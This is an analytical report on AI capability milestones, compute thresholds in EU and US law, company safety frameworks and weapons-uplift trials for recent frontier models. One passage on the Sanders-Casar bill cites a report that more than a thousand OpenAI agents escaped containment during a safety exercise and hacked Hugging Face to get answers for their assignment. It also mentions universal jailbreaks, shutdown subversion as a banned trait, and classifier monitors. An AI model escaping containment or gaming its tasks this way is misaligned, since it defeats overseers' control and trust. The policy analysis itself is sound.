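In October 2025, the same month as the Microsoft agreement, Altman set two milestones for automating OpenAI's research: an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first milestone "according to our measurements".

OpenAI defines an intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. This is close to the third of OpenAI's five stages, with a person in charge. The definition includes no pass rate, so a system that completed one multi-day task in ten could meet it on a generous reading.

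The evidence in the announcement was mostly about how much AI the researchers used. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the second figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Failed attempts also raise that figure, since an agent that succeeds on its fourth attempt uses more agent-workdays than one that succeeds on its first.

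OpenAI also examined success, using an AI classifier to judge tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim, because "human direction" can include intervention. But it shows how much the definition allows, especially as the tasks the definition mentions are several times longer.

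OpenAI alone judged whether it had met its goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observed that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. OpenAI has not yet defined the 2028 milestone. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" when the time came, instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

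Reaching the intern milestone triggered no duty, and OpenAI has attached none to the next one. The thresholds for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework are separate. The September announcement shows the difference between a milestone and a framework threshold. On 7 August, a month before it announced the intern, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity.

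OpenAI promised to keep publishing its progress towards AI that improves itself, and argued that it and other companies should be required to track this publicly. Pachocki went further in his own post that weekend, calling for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

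## 2023 to 2026: statutes, from compute counts to tiers that companies write themselves

Governments first regulated the largest AI models by how much computation developers used to train them, not by what they could do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU, California and New York have since written compute thresholds into statutes, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would use one to halt work on advanced models.

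Compute thresholds were appealing in large part because a company can estimate its compute before the model exists. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, adds that compute is easier to quantify and detect than algorithms or data.

| Measure | Compute line | What crossing it sets off | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, protection of the weights and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
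| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission, risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, security | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public report on each new model, incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California, with the same revenue test | Takes effect in January 2027 |
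| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | A halt to work until a new federal department has set rules | Introduced, not passed |

SB 53 sorts companies as well as models. A "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing doesn't have to, however powerful its models are. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a frontier developer whose 2026 revenue passes $500 million in March doesn't become large until 1 January 2027.

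The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

### Estimating training compute

Developers can estimate the number of operations with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

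Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each somewhat shorter than an English word on average. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of the American one, so the model counts as a systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the frontier laws in California and New York.

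For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should include only the active parameters, because the law counts operations that the computers performed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, while counting all of them would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The EU's presumption therefore covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek reported scores that matched or beat Llama's on most of its tests.

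### How a model enters the EU's upper tier

The EU AI Act imposes some duties on every maker of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation, and stricter ones on makers of models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the boundary moves as the best models improve. The Act uses compute only as a proxy for these capabilities, presuming that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

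The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Notification.** The company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition or learning that it will be met. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 expect companies to estimate the total before a large training run begins. If the plan already exceeds 10²⁵, the two weeks can run out before training has started.
2. **Rebuttal.** The company may argue in its notification that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The guidelines treat the upper-tier duties as applying while the Commission considers the argument, so a weak rebuttal doesn't buy time.
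3. **Designation.** The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier when its compute is below the line. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include test results, the size and quality of the training data, and reach, and it presumes a large effect on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.
4. **Reassessment.** A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask it to think again, but not until six months after the decision.

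The burden of proof therefore depends on training compute. The company has to show that the risk is absent if its model is above 10²⁵ operations (rule-out), while the Commission has to show that the risk is present if the model is below that threshold (rule-in). A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations may be as dangerous as one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵, but its developer's upper-tier duties begin only if officials notice and act.

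Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's threshold for a whole new model. Almost nobody uses that much compute to adapt a model. The rule spares thousands of small firms from obligations they couldn't meet, but it measures the size of a change rather than its effect. A company that undid a model's safety training, at less than 1% of the original cost by Anthropic's estimate, would stay far below the one-third threshold.

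The upper-tier duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

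The Act is less clear about how far the duties extend before release. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, yet under its recitals companies should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. A company may have to notify the Commission about a model in training and still dispute whether the Act governs its internal tests.

### What the count misses

The comparison between Llama and DeepSeek is a small example of the main objection to compute thresholds, that better training methods get more ability from the same compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and new models could have that ability while falling outside SB 53's scope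 long before then.

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that combined a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations with a test of training cost. He objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. SB 53 requires less of companies above the threshold, mostly that they be open about their own safety plans, so setting the threshold in the wrong place does less damage.

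Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the leading companies also benefit from better methods. These companies use the compute they save to train more capable models, so new dangers should still appear first in the largest training runs, which are above the threshold. This argument works for a law meant to catch dangerous abilities when they first appear, but not for one meant to cover every model that has them. A model that can guide someone through making a weapon is just as dangerous after better models exist.

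Lawmakers have also left ways to adjust the threshold. The Commission can amend the EU's without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature would have to adopt them. Ayobami suggests a band instead of a single threshold. The rules would cover all developers above 10²⁶ operations, and a regulator would decide case by case between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, based on signs such as a model that can modify itself or a focus on advanced cyber operations. DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen within this band. Ayobami takes the idea from American banking law, which lets the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to selected banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion.

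Another objection concerns work done after the initial training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from this stage, although more compute in initial training still helps. It describes two kinds of technique, which the laws treat differently. Refining a finished model for particular tasks is more training, and both the EU and California add it to the total. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations in initial training and 2 × 10²⁵ in refinement therefore exceeds California's threshold. Letting a model compute for longer before it answers counts as use rather than training, so it adds nothing to the total. The report found that this second technique produced particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

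A threshold could include computation at the time of use, but the total would then depend on the customer. One user might run a model on a problem for a minute and another for a day. The developer wouldn't know the total even at release, so compute would lose its main advantage, which is that developers can know it in advance.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, a level that only the largest projects had reached two years earlier. If the threshold stays the same while chips get cheaper, the upper tier will fill with models that nobody considers advanced. The EU's rebuttal procedure is supposed to remove such models from the tier one at a time.

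### Laws that enforce a company's own tiers

A law can use compute to decide which companies it covers, but not to decide what safeguards a particular model needs. For the safeguards, the EU and California turned to the safety frameworks that companies were already writing. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". It must also describe how the company applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews them before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify where any threshold should be or what safeguard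 should follow. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that follow it have an accepted way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Other companies have to convince the European Commission by other means. Signatories define "systemic risk tiers" for each of four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must base the tiers on model capabilities, make them "measurable", and include at least one tier "that has not been reached by the model".

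Under that last condition, a company whose most advanced model passes the top tier has to define another before it can say what would make the next model unacceptable. Signatories also estimate when they will pass the highest tier they have reached, and they allow a safety margin for errors in testing. They have to settle the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. A company must therefore write down its boundaries before customers get the model, but its own staff may already have seen the first test results.

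### What a regulator can do with "significantly"

When a law requires a company to keep commitments it wrote itself, the law's strictness depends on those commitments. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, has a threshold for systems able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. Suppose another company puts the same words into the framework it publishes under SB 53 and runs a trial on harmless laboratory work. Novices complete 20% of the steps correctly without the model and 32% with it. The company concludes that a gain of 12 percentage points is not significant help and releases the model with ordinary safeguards.

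If the framework had set the threshold at 10 points, the attorney general would need only the trial's results to prove a breach. Because it says "significantly" instead, the state has to show that the company misapplied a word it chose and never defined. SB 53 also protects statements about catastrophic risk that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state might win if the trial had shown 60 points, or if internal emails called the result significant. With a less extreme result and no such emails, it would be asking a court to prefer one expert's reading of the word to another's.

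A company with a precise framework is thus easier to sue than one with a vague framework, even if it is more careful. A lawyer advising on the next version of either framework would have a reason to recommend removing the number. SB 53 does little to discourage this. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, so the change can take effect before anyone outside knows about it. In at least one early dispute over compliance with the law, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its own framework required.

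Tiers that companies write themselves also differ between companies. Ayobami describes two laboratories with functionally similar models, where one's threshold triggers a pause and the other's does not. He blames phrases such as "significant uplift" and "uniquely enable", both from Meta's framework. He proposes that a regulator define each level by a list of demonstrations. A model would be in a level if it managed any one of them, or a task of equal complexity. For automated research, his third level includes a model that does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or that more than doubles the speed at which a research team produces leading capabilities.

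Ayobami's lists would settle many cases that "significant" leaves open and apply the same boundary to every company. A regulator would still have to judge what counts as "equal complexity". Ayobami accepts that the laboratories are better placed than regulators to evaluate their own models, so he would add compulsory reports and government-accredited auditors. Without these, a regulator might not know which models a list covered, even if the list was clear.

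The Code's word "measurable" brings it closer to his position. A signatory that wrote only "significantly" would have to explain how it measures significance, and the Commission can test the model and ask questions while it considers the answer. The EU duties do not depend entirely on the company's tiers, because the Act itself requires the maker of an upper-tier model to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission could therefore object to a threshold that is clear but much too high. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

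Some companies doubt that they can be much more exact. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should decide whose arguments are adequate. If Anthropic is right, taking the decision away from the company would do more to fix the problem of vague wording than better wording would. Anthropic also signed the Code, which requires measurable tiers, so it has to give the EU some of the detail that, according to its own policy, is not yet available.

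### How many deaths make a catastrophe

California's SB 53 and Anthropic's policy define "catastrophic risk" differently. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably and materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

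Anthropic uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. This definition is less exact than the one in its 2023 policy, which gave a scale for deaths and damage. Anthropic addresses SB 53 and similar laws in separate compliance documents.

Neither SB 53's definition of catastrophe nor the one in Anthropic's policy is simply stricter than the other. An unsupervised model that broke into hospital computers and caused $2 billion in damage would meet SB 53's definition but probably not Anthropic's, since the world's systems would survive it. Only Anthropic's definition has room for a case where AI shifts military or economic power to one country over several years, with no single incident and no countable victims.

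A company has sensible reasons for keeping the two documents separate. It can focus its main policy on the worst outcomes and avoid rewriting it whenever a legislature picks a new threshold. New York's first version of the RAISE Act, for example, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. But the separation affects how far readers can rely on a company's promises. If Anthropic states in its voluntary policy that catastrophic risk is low, a reader who knows California's definition may take this as a statement about incidents that kill 50 people. The commitments that California can most readily enforce are in the other document.

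EU law uses a still wider term, "systemic risk". Such a risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant effect on the EU market, whether through a model's reach or through its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no casualty figure. The companies' frameworks also use the word "significant", but in the statute the Commission interprets it first and the EU's courts make the final decision.

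Congress may eventually replace the state definitions. In June, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, it would define "catastrophic risk", "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" in federal law, along with "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It would also define a category of independent verification organisations, which would bring an outside assessor into the scheme. The bill remains a draft. On 4 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute noted in its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal for compulsory independent testing, that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release.

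### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a far more drastic duty tied to a capability milestone. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to build a system that is more capable than people. A company that broke the law could face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls the "corporate death penalty". Given these penalties, developers would need to know exactly which systems count as more capable than people.

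The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September 2026 defined it as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill they introduced on 23 September covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The best models of late 2026 would arguably have met the first definition, just as they have a good claim to be Competent AGI. Whether they meet the second depends on which humans they are compared with. They are close to beating the median professional at most tasks, but beating the best professional is a much higher standard.

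A system also counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No laboratory can test for that ability, and no developer could prove that a sufficiently capable model lacks it. A prosecutor would have to rely on expert opinion about what a system might do.

The bill doesn't wait for either condition. It also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a system needs only one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) identifies two of them, and the sponsors' summaries describe two more abilities as warning signs or dangers:

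- the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, which comes first in the bill's list;
- getting round restrictions in order to hack into computers, also on the list;
- changing its own functions, which the summary of the introduced bill gives as a warning sign;
- subverting commands to shut down, which the earlier summary names as a capability that the new agency would have companies remove.

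Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Its best evidence is a press release in which the bill's sponsors say that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The magazine is right about hacking. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. Because a system needs only one of the listed traits to be banned, the ban would cover at least those agents from its first day.

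The research trait is more debatable. Reason holds that "automate" needs no adverb, so disputing "greatly" won't help a developer. But the bill refers to automating "the process" of research. If that means the whole process, current systems don't qualify, since OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its staff gave them. If it means parts of the process, models crossed the boundary some years ago, because they have been writing and running research code for a long time. A judge could reasonably choose either reading, and the sponsors' press release supports the second.

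The sponsors might answer that they intend to cover today's systems. They regard AI as an existential threat, and a ban that starts only when a superintelligent system exists would start too late. This is a reasonable argument for early triggers, and it resembles the safety buffers in company frameworks. But those buffers trigger precautions, such as a pause or tighter security, while this ban treats a system that shows a precursor the same way as superintelligence itself. It applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys the system, including inside a company, and criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The definition of superintelligence therefore has little effect on when the ban begins, since almost any system that met it would have shown a precursor first.

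The earlier summary suggests that companies could bring existing models into compliance, because the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Until that was done, though, a company would still possess a system with a banned trait.

The bill's other trigger, a count of training operations, is far easier to apply. Stan reports that work on any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more would stop at once, and that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The threshold isn't very selective, because Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone has been able to download since 2024, is above it. The end of the pause is less clearly defined, since officials would decide when the department was fully staffed.

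Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the plan on the day it was announced, although he had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but not a permanent ban that the United States adopts alone. Whether a ban is temporary also affects how much harm a poor definition can do. A pause ends, which limits the harm and lets lawmakers correct the definition, while a permanent criminal ban leaves the error in place until Congress acts again.

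S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, attaches milder consequences to the same milestone. According to its text on congress.wiki, a federal programme would test advanced systems and draw up options, possibly including nationalisation, for use if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". That phrase is at least as vague as anything in the Sanders and Casar bill, but it only guides officials' planning, and misjudging it carries no prison sentence.

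Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them. Casar says a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. *Reason* points out that the existing bill uses the term once and doesn't define it. The drafters of a narrower ban would therefore have to decide how much of the work an AI must do before its developer has broken the law.

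## 2025 and early 2026: the first models treated as over a threshold

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a new model was at or near one of their capability thresholds, but none announced that a model had crossed one. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they couldn't show that their models were below the thresholds, while Google DeepMind reported that its models had passed early-warning lines. In February 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a model's ability to assist cyberattacks. A dispute over one clause of OpenAI's framework became an early test of California's SB 53.

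| Model | Danger | What the developer concluded | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Cyberattacks | Below the CCL, but past the early-warning line | A response plan |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | No "definitive evidence" of High, but treated as High | Safeguards for High |
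| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyberattacks | Could not rule out High | Safeguards against misuse; others in dispute |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's CBRN threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic science or engineering backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. In February 2025 the company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below this threshold for ASL-2 safeguards, but the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to give its next leading model ASL-3 safeguards, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. If it had waited, it might have had to delay the model's release while it built them.

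That model was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's own weapons tests covered only biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration handled nuclear and radiological testing. Anthropic doesn't publish the results of that testing. For most of the biology tests, Anthropic had specified what score would cause concern.

| Test | Score that matters | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
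| Novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score: acceptable risk. At least 5 times: significant extra risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks that the model does itself | Below 50%: ruled out. Above 80%: ruled in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above it, as was Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
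| Four sets of questions about laboratory work | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

These results were mixed. On one virology task, the model scored above the level that would rule it in, but it scored slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet on weapons questions. The novices' result was within the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out ASL-3. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, who questioned the model over three days without a fixed pass mark, reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

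Anthropic kept a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at ASL-2. It scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, in the middle range that called for further evaluation. The other evidence on Sonnet was more reassuring, so the decision is defensible. But Anthropic emphasised that Sonnet was below the rule-in score, whereas for Opus it emphasised that it could not rule out the danger.

In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and presented the safeguards as a precaution. But as Anthropic described the policy, it required them unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold. Anthropic had not ruled out the need for ASL-3, so on that wording the safeguards were compulsory. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. It also wrote that models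 take longer to assess as they approach a threshold, so under this rule a slow assessment is enough to keep the safeguards compulsory.

The new deployment safeguards are meant to block extended help with weapons, not single facts such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Separate language models, called classifiers, check users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless exchanges. It also pays outsiders to report "universal jailbreaks", prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards.

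For security, Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls under a policy clause it had amended days earlier. Two people must authorise access to the model's weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at the limited speed, which gives staff more chance to notice.

### What an uplift trial can settle

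An uplift trial compares what people achieve with a model and without it. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, so that the trial would measure what the model could contribute if it never refused. Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as high.

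With so few people, that ratio is very uncertain. Anthropic reported each average with a margin of 13 points either way. If the true averages were 38% without the model and 50% with it, the uplift was only 1.3. If they were 12% and 76%, it was 6.3, well into the range of significant extra risk. Both extremes are unlikely, but the uplift would have reached the lower limit of 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%.

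The upper limit of 5 was impossible to reach, because with a control score of 25%, even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which apparently means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, but the largest possible gap was 75. So the trial could only show that the risk was acceptable or leave the question open.

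The ratio is also hard to translate into real-world risk. Suppose an attack has five steps that must all work, and a person's test score is their chance of getting each step right. A person with a 25% chance at each step succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, while a person with a 63% chance succeeds about once in ten. An uplift of 2.5 on the test then becomes a hundredfold increase in successful attacks. But if one of the steps takes laboratory skill that neither person has, both fail every time and the model makes no difference. That is a real possibility, since all the participants in Anthropic's trial made critical errors. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from test results, and says it isn't sure how well uplift on a test carries over.

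Laboratory trials could narrow this gap. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill may stop fewer novices than many experts assume. Eight people are too few to establish either point. By September 2025, Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger study.

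Even with a larger study, someone would have to decide how much help counts as "significant". In its policy, Anthropic considered an attacker with funding and up to a year, compared with someone using the online resources of 2023. Its two-day trial was a rough substitute for that scenario. The company based the 2.8 limit on its own analysis of possible attacks, and it withholds their details to avoid encouraging anyone. Outsiders can therefore check whether the result was below 2.8 but not whether 2.8 was the right limit.

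Few companies had even this much evidence. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a human uplift trial. Multiple-choice tests are cheaper, but they can no longer do much to rule out dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI found that models were approaching perfect scores on most of the published tests on dangerous biology and clearly beating human experts.

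The Frontier Model Forum published the industry's shared view of the biological threshold on 12 May 2025, ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The Forum says a model crosses the threshold when it "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers need. This is potentially a lower threshold than Anthropic's, because saving an attacker time could count even if the attack became no more likely to succeed. Claude Opus 4 arguably met it, since novices who used the model wrote much better plans in the same two days.

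But the Forum warns that better information may not get an attacker past practical obstacles, such as access to a laboratory. It advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence, though it cannot specify which combination is enough, and to treat the threshold mainly as a reason for more assessment or more safeguards. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Opus 4.

### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. For that rating, a model must be able to give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" of this ability but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

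The test scores alone didn't force the decision. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions. It had the best score of the models on 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but was below the median expert's 42%. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, it and every other model tested beat a strong expert's score of 63%, but it fell short of the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Its clearest gain was on questions that required a thorough literature search. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard ones, and it answered four, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

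Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. Their views are weak evidence that it had crossed a threshold defined by help to novices. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

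OpenAI made this decision because it considered its previous models already "on the cusp" of High, and argued that a series of improvements could take a model across the threshold even if each seemed minor by itself. This is a sensible response to what Anthropic, in reporting its Claude 4 tests, called a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the product without such safeguards.

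OpenAI ran a trial with novices too, but on a pre-release version of the product with safeguards in place, so it tested whether the safeguards worked and couldn't measure what the model was capable of. Participants took one-hour quizzes on two biological agents. Their average score on one was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it, and on the other it was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations. The results fit poorly with an effect of that size, but a smaller one is still possible. The quizzes were also far shorter than the misuse OpenAI was worried about, in which an attacker would work with the model for weeks or months.

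OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a model rated High once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, so ChatGPT agent and its High rating came out on the same day. Two automated monitors check all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. The first picks out anything about biology, and the second classifies whether that content is dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the second caught 84% of the dangerous content. OpenAI also bans users who try to create a biological threat. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched all of them.

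The following month, OpenAI used almost the same words for the reasoning version of GPT-5, again without "definitive evidence". By February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. Bengio and colleagues found that multiple companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

### Gemini 2.5 and the early warning

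In June 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of its CCLs but had triggered an early warning for the one on significant help with high-impact cyberattacks. The company thought a model might reach that CCL in the foreseeable future. In response, it planned to test cyber abilities more often and speed up work on safeguards. In August it reported a similar warning about CBRN weapons for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer.

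Anthropic and OpenAI said they didn't know whether their models had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro was still below it, so the company had to make a plan but didn't yet have to put the safeguards in place. Anthropic had used its results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in much the same way, as a reason to prepare. The drawback is that the next step depends on a further judgement. For biology, Google DeepMind has to decide whether a model can "significantly assist" an attacker with few resources and whether this would cause a "substantial" increase in the attacker's ability to kill large numbers of people. Its framework doesn't define either term with a number.

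### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the company's first product with a High rating in cybersecurity. A model gets this rating if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

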